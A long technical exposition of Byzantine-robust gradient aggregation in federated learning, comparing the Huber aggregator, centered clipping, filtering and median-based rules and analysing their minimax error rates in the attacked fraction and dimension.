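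Weiszfeld's original algorithm has a difficulty that a positive threshold removes. Its weights are 1/‖Xᵢ − cₖ‖, so it divides by zero if the current point coincides with an update. The Huber weights never exceed 1, and a short argument shows that h always approaches its minimum. If u₀ is the current distance to an update and w is its weight, then for every other distance u

φ(u) ≤ φ(u₀) + (w/2)(u² − u₀²).

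The right-hand side equals φ at the current distance and is at least φ everywhere else. The weighted average minimises the sum of these upper bounds over all clients, so each pass lowers h by at least ‖∇h(cₖ)‖²/(2m). Since h is never negative, the gradient tends to zero. The points cₖ stay in a bounded region and h is convex, so h(cₖ) tends to the minimum of h.

*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) had already used the same iteration, a smoothed version of Weiszfeld's algorithm, to compute the geometric median. *FedSECA* (2024) gives the algorithm's weights as proportional to 1/max(ν, ‖Xᵢ − cₖ‖), where ν is a smoothing parameter. Multiplying every weight by ν leaves the weighted average unchanged and gives min(1, ν/‖Xᵢ − cₖ‖), which is the Huber weight with T = ν.

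The smoothed geometric median uses a very small ν to make the geometric median easier to compute, whereas Zhao and colleagues set T on the scale of the honest updates' spread so that most honest updates get full weight. They also repeat the iteration until it converges, while *FedSECA* runs three passes in its experiments with the smoothed geometric median. In the example with T = 1, three passes from the corrupted mean would leave the estimate at 1.41.

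### Centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed centered clipping about three years before the Huber aggregator. From a starting point v₀, the server repeats

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + (1/m)(p₁(vₖ) + … + pₘ(vₖ)),

where pᵢ is the pull defined above and the clipping radius, which they write τ, plays the part of T. In words, the server clips every update to within τ of the current point and averages the results. Gaucher and colleagues observe that these are gradient descent steps on the Huber objective, because the sum of the pulls is −∇h.

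The reweighting iteration also moves along −∇h, but it divides by the sum of the weights instead of m. That sum is at most m, so reweighting steps are at least as long as centered clipping steps, and much longer when the current point is far from most updates. Starting from 20.8 with T = 1, centered clipping initially moves by 0.6 per step, because the clipped differences are −1 for eight clients and +1 for two. It takes 35 steps to reach 1.25, compared with four for reweighting. If the attackers report a million and the server starts from the mean, centered clipping takes more than 300,000 steps.

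With a fixed threshold, both procedures stop only where the pulls cancel, so if the server runs each to convergence, both minimise the same Huber objective. They therefore give the same answer whenever the minimiser is unique. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove an equivalence between the two rules using convex conjugates. A related identity makes the connection visible:

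φ(‖s − X‖) = min over z of [½‖s − z‖² + T‖z − X‖].

The best z is the clipped update, which is X itself if X lies within T of s and otherwise the point at distance T from s in the direction of X. The server can therefore minimise h by alternately clipping the updates with s fixed and moving s to the mean of the clipped updates. One round of this is one step of centered clipping.

The right-hand side of the identity is a *Moreau envelope*, a standard way to smooth a function with a kink. *Robustness and Personalization in Federated Learning* (2020) uses it to smooth the geometric median. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the sum of absolute coordinates gives a smoothed coordinate-wise median instead.

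The clipping radius changes from step to step in both the theorem of Wang and colleagues and an algorithm by Gaucher and colleagues. If the radius and the point both converge, the point's limit still minimises the Huber objective for the final radius. For example, if the server runs the algorithm of Gaucher and colleagues on the ten reports, starting from the median of 1.05 and allowing for two attackers, the radius falls from 0.35 to 0.3 and the output converges to 1.1, which is also the Huber aggregate for T = 0.3.

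### One step from an old starting point

The equivalence need not hold for centered clipping in its default form, where the server takes a single step per round from the previous round's aggregate. No pull is longer than τ, so one step moves the point by at most τ. Suppose the previous aggregate was 3 and the clients now send the ten reports of the example. With τ = 1, one step leads to 2.4, while the Huber aggregate is 1.25. Starting from 1.5, one step leads to 1.3, which is much closer. The default is therefore accurate when the gradient changes slowly between rounds relative to τ.

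The two rules also differ at very small thresholds. The Huber aggregate approaches the geometric median as T shrinks, but a fixed number of clipping steps with a tiny τ leaves the output almost at the initial guess, as Gaucher and colleagues point out.

The theory of Karimireddy and colleagues makes a similar distinction. Suppose that ε ≤ 0.1 and that the expected squared distance between any two honest updates is at most ρ². They prove that, with suitable radii, the squared distance from vₖ to the honest mean is on average at most

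3(9.7ε)ᵏ · (the initial squared distance) + 4000ερ².

From any starting point, enough steps bring the error down to the order of the second term. If the initial squared distance is at most ρ² on average, one step is enough.

The constants are very loose. At ε = 0.1, the second term allows an error of 20ρ, far more than the typical distance between two honest updates, and the first term shrinks by only 3% per step. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these numbers. The radii in the theory also depend on the variance of the honest updates, which the server does not know.

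Their evidence for the one-step default is an experiment in which they trained an image classifier on 25 machines under attack, with one, three or five clipping steps per round and radii of 0.1, 10 and 1,000. Final accuracy changed little across these settings. Wang and colleagues note that the attacks centered clipping had been shown to resist, such as bit-flipping, use vectors no larger than the honest ones. If a radius of 1,000 worked about as well as one of 0.1, clipping probably had little effect in that test, so the result is weak evidence about large outliers.

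With a single clipping step, the server needs only the sum of the clipped differences, not each update separately. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore describe the rule as compatible with secure aggregation. Another mechanism would still have to ensure that every client's contribution was clipped.

Neither rule alone protects against attackers who make small changes in the same direction over many rounds. When honest clients draw fresh random samples each round, the noise in their gradients can mask such changes. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the damage persists for any algorithm that does not track which client sent which update. Starting from the previous aggregate does not solve this, because the aggregate does not contain that information.

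Their remedy is *momentum*, in which each client sends a running average of its recent gradients. The noise in honest clients' gradients partly averages out over time, which makes an attacker's consistent push easier to limit. Zhao and colleagues analyse an algorithm without momentum, but its honest clients compute each gradient from all their samples, so they add no new sampling noise each round.

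## What it means to be optimal in the attacked fraction

Zhao and colleagues describe the error of their aggregator as nearly minimax optimal in ε. The *minimax rate* of a problem is the smallest worst-case error that any rule can guarantee, up to constant factors and sometimes logarithms. For an aggregator g and a class of possible data distributions, the worst case covers both the distribution and the attack:

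minimax error = inf over rules g of [sup over distributions P and attacks of ‖g − μ(P)‖],

where μ(P) is the true mean, here the true gradient. The reports are random, so a lower bound on this error says that every rule errs by at least that much with some fixed probability. The supremum has to include the distributions. Yin and colleagues point out that no attack affects a server that always outputs zero, but such a server learns nothing.

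A rule is optimal in ε if its worst-case error grows with ε at the same rate as the minimax error when everything else, including the number of parameters d, stays fixed. Optimality in ε therefore depends on the class of distributions, and a rule can be optimal in ε but far from optimal in d.

### A shift that attackers can hide

The lower bound is easiest to prove in one dimension. Suppose the honest reports have either density p₁ with mean μ₁ or density p₂ with mean μ₂, and the server does not know which. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It equals the area between the two curves where p₂ lies above p₁. This area is the integral of (p₂ − p₁)₊, where the subscript means that negative values count as zero.

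Yin and colleagues simplify the proof by making each client Byzantine with probability ε, independently of the others. With 500 clients and ε = 0.2, the number of attackers then varies, but usually stays within about 18 of 100. Suppose the total variation distance is exactly ε/(1 − ε). If the truth is p₁, the attackers draw their reports from the density q₁, and if the truth is p₂, they draw them from q₂:

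q₁ = ((1 − ε)/ε)(p₂ − p₁)₊ and q₂ = ((1 − ε)/ε)(p₁ − p₂)₊.

Each has total area 1, so both are proper densities. Adding the honest and the false reports gives

(1 − ε)p₁ + εq₁ = (1 − ε)max(p₁, p₂) = (1 − ε)p₂ + εq₂.

The server therefore receives reports with the same distribution whichever density is true. If the distance is smaller than ε/(1 − ε), the attackers need only some of their reports to make the distributions match and can draw the rest from any distribution that is the same in both cases.

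Any output lies at least |μ₁ − μ₂|/2 from one of the two means. Since the output has the same distribution in both cases, the error reaches |μ₁ − μ₂|/2 with probability at least one half in at least one of them. This bound holds for every aggregation rule, regardless of its running time.

It remains to find how far apart the means can be. If an honest client averages n Gaussian samples with standard deviation σ, its report is Gaussian with standard deviation σ/√n. Two such distributions with means δ apart have total variation distance 2Φ(√n·δ/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting this equal to ε/(1 − ε) gives

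δ = (2σ/√n) · Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

which is about 2.5εσ/√n for small ε. With σ = 1, n = 100 and ε = 0.1, the attackers can hide a shift of about 0.028, so no rule can guarantee an error below 0.014.

The attack that achieves this uses unremarkable values. When the true mean is 0 and the honest reports have a standard deviation of 0.1, the false reports all lie above 0.014 and are most common near 0.11, and only about one in seven exceeds 0.21. The combined reports are symmetric around 0.014, so with many clients the mean, the median and the Huber aggregator all return about 0.014.

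The bound would hold even if every client uploaded all its samples, provided that attackers could invent theirs. This is because Yin and colleagues compare the distributions of the clients' complete data sets, which for Gaussian samples are exactly as far apart in total variation as the distributions of the averages.

The unavoidable error in the example rises slowly at first as ε approaches one half, to 0.097 at ε = 0.4 and 0.21 at ε = 0.49. It grows roughly in proportion to √log(1/(1 − 2ε)) and becomes unbounded at ε = 0.5, where the attackers can imitate a complete second population of honest clients. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) shows that an algorithm can match this growth in any dimension for data with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows somewhat faster than any fixed power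 of the input size.

### Attackers and sampling noise

Even without attackers, nobody can estimate the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian from N samples with an error much below √(d/N). The minimax error is at least as large as each of the two bounds, so it is at least of order

ε/√n + √(d/N).

Since N = mn, the attackers' term is larger when ε exceeds √(d/m), which means more than about √(dm) attackers. With d fixed, this number grows as √m. For a single parameter, it is about 22 attackers among 500 clients, or 1,000 among a million. If the server uses an optimal rule, a smaller group can do little more harm than the sampling noise already does.

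The number of samples per client cancels out of this comparison because giving every client more data reduces both terms in the same proportion. Adding clients while ε stays the same reduces only the sampling term, so a given attacked fraction matters more in a large federation than in a small one.

In the regression simulation by Zhao and colleagues, d/m is 0.1, so the attackers' term in the lower bound would exceed the sampling term only if ε were above 0.32. The simulation used ε = 0.2, which makes the attackers' term 0.045 and the sampling term 0.071, ignoring constants.

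### What the tails of the data change

The Gaussian lower bound also holds for any class of distributions that contains the Gaussians, such as the sub-exponential distributions. For that class, the trimmed mean attains the bound up to logarithmic factors when d is fixed, so the error can be linear in ε. If the variance is known to be bounded but nothing else is known about the distribution, no server can do as well, because attackers can pretend to hold rare but important data.

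Suppose again that n = 100, that the variance of a single sample is at most 1, and that ε = 0.01. One possibility is that every sample equals 0. Another is that a sample equals 99 with probability about 1 in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, so the variance is about 1 and the mean is about 0.010. Roughly 1% of honest clients then hold one of the rare samples and report about 1, and the others report 0.

The server receives 99% zeros and 1% ones. If every sample is 0, the ones come from attackers who imitate clients with rare data. If the rare samples exist, the ones come from honest clients, and the attackers report 0. Discarding the ones gives the correct mean in the first case but misses it by 0.010 in the second, while keeping them lets the attackers shift the estimate in the first case.

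In general, the rare value has a probability of about ε/n and a size of about σ√(n/ε), so the hidden shift is about σ√(ε/n). *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a construction of this kind to prove a lower bound of order σ√(ε/n + d/N). The paper assumes *bounded covariance*, meaning the variance of a single gradient is at most σ² in every direction. The table compares the shifts that attackers can hide with n = 100 and σ = 1.

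| ε | Gaussian samples | Rare large samples, same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.0032 |

At ε = 0.1 the tails hardly matter, but at ε = 0.001 the rare samples allow a shift more than twelve times as large. Whether a rule is optimal in ε therefore depends mostly on how it behaves at small attacked fractions.

Sub-exponential tails rule out the construction. With a sub-exponential parameter of 1, a sample lies 99 from the mean with probability at most about 10⁻²¹, far below one in 10,000. Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median assumes only bounded skewness, but this also excludes the example, whose absolute skewness is about 99. If third moments are bounded, rare samples can hide a shift of order at most (ε/n)^(2/3). The median's rate of ε/√n + 1/√N + 1/n already covers a shift of that size.

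The two papers therefore do not contradict each other, although one reports an error linear in ε and the other an error of order √ε. Zhu and colleagues attribute the earlier work's better dependence on ε to its stronger assumptions. However, their introduction names ε/√n + √(d/N) as the optimal rate under bounded covariance alone, which contradicts their own lower bound.

### Optimal in ε but not in d

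The attackers' term in the lower bound, ε/√n, does not contain d. The bound that Zhao and colleagues prove for the Huber aggregator is, for ε well below one half and up to a logarithmic factor,

√d · (ε/√n + 1/√N).

The method's sampling term matches the lower bound, but its attackers' term is too large by a factor of √d. The paper acknowledges this and calls the dependence on d the method's only drawback. In the regression simulation, the attackers' term is 0.32, compared with 0.045 in the lower bound.

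A better proof would not close this gap. For most honest reports to receive full weight, the threshold T must be about as large as their typical distance from the mean, √(d/n). If all attackers then exert the maximum influence T in the same direction, they move the output by about εT/(1 − ε), which is of order ε√(d/n).

Coordinate-wise rules have a similar weakness, because one false vector can be too high in every coordinate. Let d = 50 and n = 20, and suppose that every coordinate of an honest report has a standard deviation of 0.22. An attacker who adds 0.22 to every coordinate of the true gradient sends a vector 1.58 from the truth, which is the typical distance of an honest report. Neither that distance nor any single coordinate distinguishes the false vector from an honest one.

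The attackers can be detected because they all err in the same direction. Along the diagonal, the direction in which all coordinates rise equally, honest reports have a standard deviation of 0.22, while the attackers' reports are 1.58 from the true value. If 20% of clients do this, the variance of all reports along the diagonal rises from 0.05 to 0.44. A rule can detect this increase if it examines every direction, but not if it looks only at the coordinate axes or at distances.

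The *Tukey median* is a classical rule of this kind. The depth of a point is the smallest number of reports on one side of any hyperplane through it, counting those on the hyperplane, and the Tukey median is the deepest point. Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, recall that with enough Gaussian data its error is of order ε in any dimension. Computing it in high dimensions is NP-hard in the worst case.

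Since 2016, researchers have developed faster rules that look for suspicious directions. Zhu and colleagues bring several of them to federated learning, including *filtering*, which works as follows:

1. Give every report the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and find the direction in which the weighted reports vary most.
3. If the variance in that direction is below a set limit, return the weighted mean.
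4. Otherwise, lower the weight of each report in proportion to its squared distance from the mean along that direction, so that the most distant report drops out, and return to step 2.

The stopping condition limits how far the remaining attackers can move the mean. If a share ε of the reports lies a distance D from the others in some direction, it moves the mean by εD and adds at least ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance. If the server caps the variance at c/n, then εD can be at most √(cε/((1 − ε)n)). This shift is of order √(ε/n), with no factor of d.

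Under bounded covariance, the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean have an error of order √(εd/n + d²/N), ignoring logarithmic factors. Filtering achieves an error of order √(ε/n + d/N) if the server first averages the reports in random groups, which matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. In experiments, Zhu and colleagues found that filtering worked better without the groups, even though its proven rate is then worse.

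Filtering is optimal in d, and under bounded covariance it is also optimal in ε. With sub-exponential gradients its guarantee is still of order √ε, so Zhao and colleagues list such methods as optimal in d but not in ε, and their own Huber rule as optimal in ε but not in d. The error term due to the attackers is ε√(d/n) for the Huber aggregator and √(ε/n) for filtering, so the Huber term is smaller only if ε is below 1/d.

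This means fewer than one attacker in 50 clients for a model with 50 parameters, and fewer than one in 25,000 for a small neural network with 25,000 parameters. So for most models, optimality in ε does not give the Huber aggregator the better guarantee. The comparison assumes that gradient noise is about equally strong in all directions. If most of the noise lies in a few directions, honest reports are closer together, the server can use a smaller T, and the factor √d overstates the damage.

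The advantage of the Huber aggregator is speed. In the regression example, one pass takes about 25,000 operations. Zhu and colleagues report that their filtering algorithm takes εm²d³ operations, which is about six billion for the same example. They say that more refined implementations could reduce this to roughly md. In their experiments, they instead split the parameters into blocks of 1,000 or fewer and filtered each block separately.

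Splitting the parameters into blocks loses part of the benefit of aggregating them all together, because attackers can shift every block at once. With K blocks, the total error grows by a factor of up to √K. For example, 25,000 parameters split into blocks of 1,000 make 25 blocks, so the error grows by a factor of up to 5, compared with up to 158 for a rule that treats every coordinate separately.

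### Whether a fast rule can be optimal in both

Zhao and colleagues conjecture that no aggregator can have all the properties they want, which include optimal dependence on ε and on d, a running time close to linear in m, and no need to know ε. In support, they cite Hopkins and Li as showing that, under sub-exponential tails and if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time rule can have optimal dependence on ε without an error that grows with d. Hopkins and Li prove a weaker result than this, under different assumptions.

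Hopkins and Li rely on a conjecture about graphs, the *small-set expansion hypothesis* of Raghavendra and Steurer. The *expansion* of a set of vertices is the probability that a random walk starting in the set leaves it after one step. The hypothesis holds that, for small enough sets, it is NP-hard to distinguish a graph in which some set of a given size has expansion near 0 from one in which every set of that size has expansion near 1. The reductions turn vertices into vectors, which converts questions about small sets of vertices into questions about small groups of data points.

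Under the small-set expansion hypothesis and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably check whether a set of points has well-behaved moments up to some fixed order above 2. The same holds for checking *resilience*, the property that discarding any ε share of a distribution moves its mean only slightly. Existing algorithms perform such checks as a step towards estimating the mean, so these results are an obstacle to that approach, but a different algorithm might estimate the mean without the checks.

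The other part, on estimation itself, is that no polynomial-time rule can achieve an error of smaller order than √ε for all sufficiently resilient distributions. To prove this, Hopkins and Li need a stronger hypothesis, in which the poorly expanding set is unique. They call it nonstandard and know of no earlier work that considers it. Neither part is about sub-exponential distributions, and neither follows from P ≠ NP alone.

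A distribution is *sub-Gaussian* if its tails in every direction fall at least as fast as a Gaussian's. Until 2024, the best polynomial-time rules for general sub-Gaussian data had an error of order √ε, no better than for data with bounded covariance. *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024) proved that polynomial-time rules can achieve an error of order ε^(1−1/k) for any fixed k, with no factor of d. At ε = 0.01, √ε is 0.1, while ε^(1−1/k) is 0.032 for k = 4 and 0.016 for k = 10.

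Their proof shows that, for every sub-Gaussian distribution, a short sum of squares of polynomials certifies that the moments are bounded. Researchers had suspected that some sub-Gaussian distributions have no such certificate. The proof does not contradict the earlier hardness result, because the difficult examples in that result have well-behaved moments only up to a fixed order, while sub-Gaussian distributions have them at every order.

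The table shows how the error depends on ε, up to constants, when there are enough reports and the honest ones have a spread of order 1.

| Assumption on honest reports | Smallest possible error | Known polynomial-time rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded covariance | √ε | √ε |
| Bounded p-th moments, p > 2 | ε^(1−1/p) | √ε |
| Sub-Gaussian | ε√log(1/ε) | ε^(1−1/k) for any fixed k |
| Gaussian, known covariance | ε | ε, up to logarithms |

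The last row shows that when the honest reports are Gaussian with a known covariance, a fast algorithm can achieve an error that depends near-optimally on ε and does not depend on d. For sub-Gaussian data in general, a larger k requires more data and more time, since both grow as a power of d/ε whose exponent increases with k.

This tradeoff is probably unavoidable. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite evidence that any efficient algorithm with an error of order ε^(1−1/t) needs a number of reports that grows like d to a power proportional to t. With unlimited computing time, about d/ε reports would be enough. The evidence consists of proofs that cover several broad families of algorithms, including those that use the data only through approximate averages, but not all algorithms.

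Even when the data are Gaussian, efficient algorithms may not reach the lowest possible error. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) studies the related task of recovering a data set's original average after an attacker has corrupted it. Its hard example is a mixture of two Gaussians. The smaller component's weight equals the fraction of corrupted data, and the larger component's mean is shifted in a random, unknown direction. The algorithms that the proof covers cannot distinguish this mixture from clean data, so they miss the shift.

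These results support the conjecture of Zhao and colleagues better than the paper cited for it does, but they do not settle it. Sub-Gaussian distributions are also sub-exponential, so the evidence of hardness also applies to the sub-exponential case if each client holds a single sample. If clients hold many samples, their averages are closer to Gaussian, and the problem may become easier.

For large models, the number of clients is likely to be the tighter constraint. If improving on √ε took only d² clients, a network with d = 25,000 parameters would need 625 million of them.

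## Why the Huber aggregator reaches the optimal rate, and what happens near one half

The bound √d · (ε/√n + 1/√N) for the Huber aggregator comes from Theorem 1 of Zhao and colleagues. The full theorem also has a factor that matters when nearly half the clients are attackers. It covers i.i.d. data split evenly among the clients, and it makes three further assumptions:

1. The gradient of a single sample is sub-exponential in every direction. For every unit vector v, E[exp(λ⟨v, ∇f(w, Z) − ∇F(w)⟩)] ≤ exp(σ²λ²/2) whenever |λ| ≤ 1/σ.
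2. For small r, at most C_W/rᵈ balls of radius r are needed to cover the set W of allowed parameters. Every bounded set in d dimensions has this property for some constant C_W.
3. The threshold T lies between two constant multiples of √((d/n) ln(N/δ)), where δ is the probability that the guarantee fails.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the aggregation error satisfies

Δ ≤ C · (ε/√((1 − 2ε)n) + 1/√N) · √(d ln(N/δ)),

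where C does not depend on ε. For a strongly convex loss, the final distance from the optimum is at most 2Δ/μ, as shown earlier.

In the abstract of the version published at the AAAI conference in March 2024, Zhao and colleagues claim optimal dependence on ε without qualification. After the theorem, they claim only near-optimality, up to a logarithmic factor, for fixed d and small ε.

### How far honest gradients stray

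Let Gᵢ be the gradient that client i would send if it were honest. Gᵢ is defined for attackers too, because they can lie about their data but cannot alter them. Let a be the average of all m of these gradients. The proof requires a bound r₀ on the distance from every Gᵢ to the true gradient ∇F, and a bound Δ₀ on the distance from a to ∇F. Both bounds must hold for all w in W at once.

For one client, one direction and one w, the first assumption implies that the error exceeds u with probability at most exp(−(n/2) min(u²/σ², u/σ)). Checking 6ᵈ well-spread directions controls the error in all directions at the cost of a factor of two. As in the trimmed-mean proof, a grid extends the bound to all of W. Here it has C_W(NL)ᵈ points, and the gaps between them cost 2/N. Adding up the failure probabilities over directions, grid points and clients gives

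r₀ = max(σ√(8K/n), 4σK/n) + 2/N, with K = ln(2 · 6ᵈ · m · C_W · (NL)ᵈ/δ).

The formula for Δ₀ is the same except that N replaces n and the factor m drops out of the logarithm. K grows roughly like d ln N, so r₀ is of order √(d/n) and Δ₀ is of order √(d/N) for large n, ignoring logarithms.

The grid argument requires the loss on each sample to be smooth, but the theorem assumes smoothness only for the expected loss F. Yin and colleagues state the stronger assumption explicitly.

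A more serious restriction comes from the maximum. The term of order 1/√n is the larger one only if n is at least 2K. In the regression simulation, with σ, L and C_W set to 1 and δ = 0.05, K is about 560, so each client would need about 1,120 samples, but each had only 20. With 20 samples, the formula gives r₀ = 112, although a typical honest gradient lies only about 1.6 from the truth. The theorem therefore describes how the error scales when clients hold many samples, and gives little information about that simulation. The trimmed-mean bound of Yin and colleagues also leaves out a higher-order term, of order β/n.

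The rest of the proof holds for any set of gradients within r₀ of the truth, however r₀ was obtained, so a smaller r₀ gives a proportionally better guarantee.

### The attackers' force and the honest clients' stiffness

Suppose first that nobody attacks. The average a lies within r₀ of the truth, so every Gᵢ lies within 2r₀ of a. If T is at least 2r₀, the pulls cancel at a, and the Huber aggregate equals a. This is why the bound doesn't have the 1/n term that appears in the median's bound.

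Now let εm clients attack. At a, each attacker replaces an honest pull of length at most 2r₀ with one of length at most T, so the attackers can create a total pull of at most εm(T + 2r₀).

The honest clients resist. Suppose the aggregate g settles at a distance x from a, with x at most T − 2r₀. Every honest update is then still within T of g, so no honest pull has reached its limit. Each of the (1 − ε)m honest clients pulls back towards a with an extra force of x, and together they act like one spring of stiffness (1 − ε)m. The attackers' pulls may change direction as the point moves, but they still cannot exceed T each. For the forces to balance, (1 − ε)mx can be at most εm(T + 2r₀), which gives

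‖g − a‖ ≤ ε(T + 2r₀)/(1 − ε).

It remains to rule out an aggregate further than T − 2r₀ from a, where some honest pulls may have reached their limit. At exactly that distance, the honest clients' restoring force is (1 − ε)m(T − 2r₀). This is at least εm(T + 2r₀) precisely when

T ≥ 2r₀/(1 − 2ε).

Under this condition the attackers cannot produce a net outward pull at that distance. Since the Huber objective is convex, its minimum cannot lie further out. Adding the sampling error of a gives

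Δ ≤ ε(T + 2r₀)/(1 − ε) + Δ₀.

When T and r₀ are both of order √(d/n), the attackers' term in the error is of order ε√(d/n), and the √(d/N) term comes from Δ₀. The attackers' term is linear in ε because each attacker adds at most a fixed amount to the gradient of the Huber objective, while the objective's curvature stays close to m.

With r₀ as the unit of length and T = 4, the attackers can move the aggregate by at most 0.06 at ε = 0.01, 0.67 at ε = 0.1 and 2.0 at ε = 0.25. For this threshold, the argument holds only up to ε = 0.25, where 2r₀/(1 − 2ε) reaches T.

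The term εT/(1 − ε) in the bound cannot be improved, because the ten-client example attains it. There ε = 0.2, and two attackers raised the output above the honest average by exactly T/4 once T was large enough. The other term, 2εr₀/(1 − ε), accounts for the attackers' choice of which clients to corrupt. If they corrupt the clients whose gradients lie furthest to one side, the average of the remaining honest gradients shifts to the other side, even before anyone sends a false update.

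Zhao and colleagues miss this second part in their proof for equal data sizes. They define a as the Huber aggregate of the honest clients alone, which gives a shift of at most εT/(1 − ε), but later treat it as the average over all m clients. The argument above follows their proof for unequal data sizes, which does not have this problem. They state the bound 2εT + Δ₀ for ε ≤ 1/4 and T ≥ 3r₀, and the correction changes only the constant in the second condition, to T ≥ 4r₀.

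### When more than a quarter of clients attack

As ε approaches one half, the condition on T becomes hard to meet, because T must be at least 10r₀ at ε = 0.4 and 100r₀ at ε = 0.49. Raising T to meet it would give every attacker more force, and the bound on the shift would become 4εr₀/(1 − 2ε), or 98r₀ at ε = 0.49.

For ε above 1/4, Zhao and colleagues therefore use a geometric argument that works for any T. Let r be the distance from the aggregate g to the true gradient, and suppose that r is greater than T + r₀. Every honest update is then more than T away from g and pulls on it with the full force T. The honest updates all lie in a ball of radius r₀ around the truth. Seen from g, the direction to an honest update therefore differs from the direction to the truth by an angle whose sine is at most r₀/r. Each honest pull has a component towards the truth of at least T√(1 − r₀²/r²), and the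 attackers can cancel at most εmT in total. Balance requires

(1 − ε)√(1 − r₀²/r²) ≤ ε, and therefore r ≤ r₀(1 − ε)/√(1 − 2ε).

The error is thus at most the larger of r₀(1 − ε)/√(1 − 2ε) and T + r₀.

With r₀ = 1 and T = 4, T + r₀ is 5. The other expression is 1.34 at ε = 0.4 and 3.61 at ε = 0.49, and it exceeds 5 only when ε is above about 0.495. In a federation of 500 clients, it determines the bound only if 248 or 249 are attackers.

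The guarantee jumps from about 2 to 5 as ε passes 1/4 only because the proof changes there. A small refinement to the proof removes most of it. An honest update within T of g pulls with less than full force, but its component towards the truth is still at least r − r₀. Counting such updates replaces T + r₀ in the bound with r₀ + εT/(1 − ε). The table compares the bounds for r₀ = 1 and T = 4. The stiffness column omits the sampling error Δ₀.

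| ε | Stiffness argument | Geometric argument | Geometric argument, refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 5 | 1.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 5 | 1.44 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 5 | 2.33 |
| 0.4 | Does not apply | 5 | 3.67 |
| 0.49 | Does not apply | 5 | 4.84 |
| 0.498 | Does not apply | 7.94 | 7.94 |

The geometric argument cannot replace the stiffness argument at small ε. Even with no attackers, it bounds the error only by r₀, the accuracy of a single client, because it does not account for honest clients' errors cancelling in the average.

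Minsker (2013), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, had already proved the factor (1 − ε)/√(1 − 2ε) for the geometric median, with the same reasoning about angles. The two rules share it because, under the Huber aggregator, an update further away than T pulls with the same force at any distance, as every update does under the geometric median. At ε = 0.2 the factor is 1.03, compared with 2.7 for the weaker factor of Chen and colleagues. Minsker proves that weaker factor for general Banach spaces, where the argument about angles is not available.

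### Whether the error has to grow near one half

For a single parameter, the factor disappears. If g lies far to the right of the truth, all the honest updates pull it left, so any honest majority outweighs the attackers. Minsker notes that the constant for the one-dimensional median is 1, even as the share of bad values approaches one half.

With two or more parameters, the error does grow as the attacked fraction nears one half. Suppose that 248 of 500 clients are attackers and send the same vector far to the right of the truth. Of the 252 honest updates, half lie 1 unit directly above the truth and half lie 1 unit directly below it. The Huber aggregate with T = 4 settles about 5.5 units to the right of the truth. There, the honest clients pull mostly to the left, but also slightly up or down. The vertical parts cancel, so only 98.4% of the honest pull opposes the attackers. The geometric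 bound of 5.6 is nearly exact in this case.

This arrangement resembles what happens when the model has many parameters. If noise is equally strong in all directions, the error of an honest gradient is almost perpendicular to any one direction the attackers pick.

Other rules can do better near one half if the data have light tails. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* proves that an error of order √(ε/(1 − 2ε)) is unavoidable if the data are assumed only to have bounded covariance. If the k-th moments are bounded, the unavoidable error grows only as (1 − 2ε)^(−1/k), and for Gaussian data it grows as √log(1/(1 − 2ε)), as given above.

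Near ε = 1/2, attackers can make two possible honest distributions indistinguishable even if they share only about 1 − 2ε of their probability. The means can then be far apart only if the shared part lies far out in the tails. Under the sub-exponential assumption of Theorem 1, the mean of a part with probability 1 − 2ε differs from the overall mean by at most order log(1/(1 − 2ε)), in units of the spread. The table compares these growth factors, without constants.

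| ε | Trimmed-mean bound, 1/(1 − 2ε) | Huber bound, 1/√(1 − 2ε) | Sub-exponential limit, ln(1/(1 − 2ε)) | Gaussian limit, √ln(1/(1 − 2ε)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 0.49 | 50 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.498 | 250 | 15.8 | 5.5 | 2.3 |

The form of the Huber factor is therefore unavoidable only for the class of distributions with bounded covariance, which is wider than the class Theorem 1 covers. For clients with unequal amounts of data, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound with only the weaker factor 1/(1 − 2ε).

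### The comparison with other rules

Zhao and colleagues summarise their case for the Huber aggregator in a table with five criteria. A method meets the "near one half" criterion if its error grows by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − 2ε). "High-dimensional rules" are methods such as filtering.

| Rule | Needs no knowledge of ε | Optimal in ε | Good near one half | Time near-linear in m | Optimal in d |
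|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | No | No | No | No | No |
| Geometric median of means | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coordinate-wise median | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trimmed mean | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| High-dimensional rules | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Huber aggregator | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the coordinate-wise median and the Huber aggregator are listed as needing no knowledge of ε. The Huber aggregator does not need it because the theorem's range for T does not involve ε, though T must still suit the spread of the honest updates.

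In the column on optimality in ε, the Huber aggregator has the same entry as the trimmed mean, which also reaches the optimal rate when ε is small and β is set close to ε. The median is marked "No" because of its 1/n term, which matters only when clients outnumber the samples per client, and not because of how its error grows with ε.

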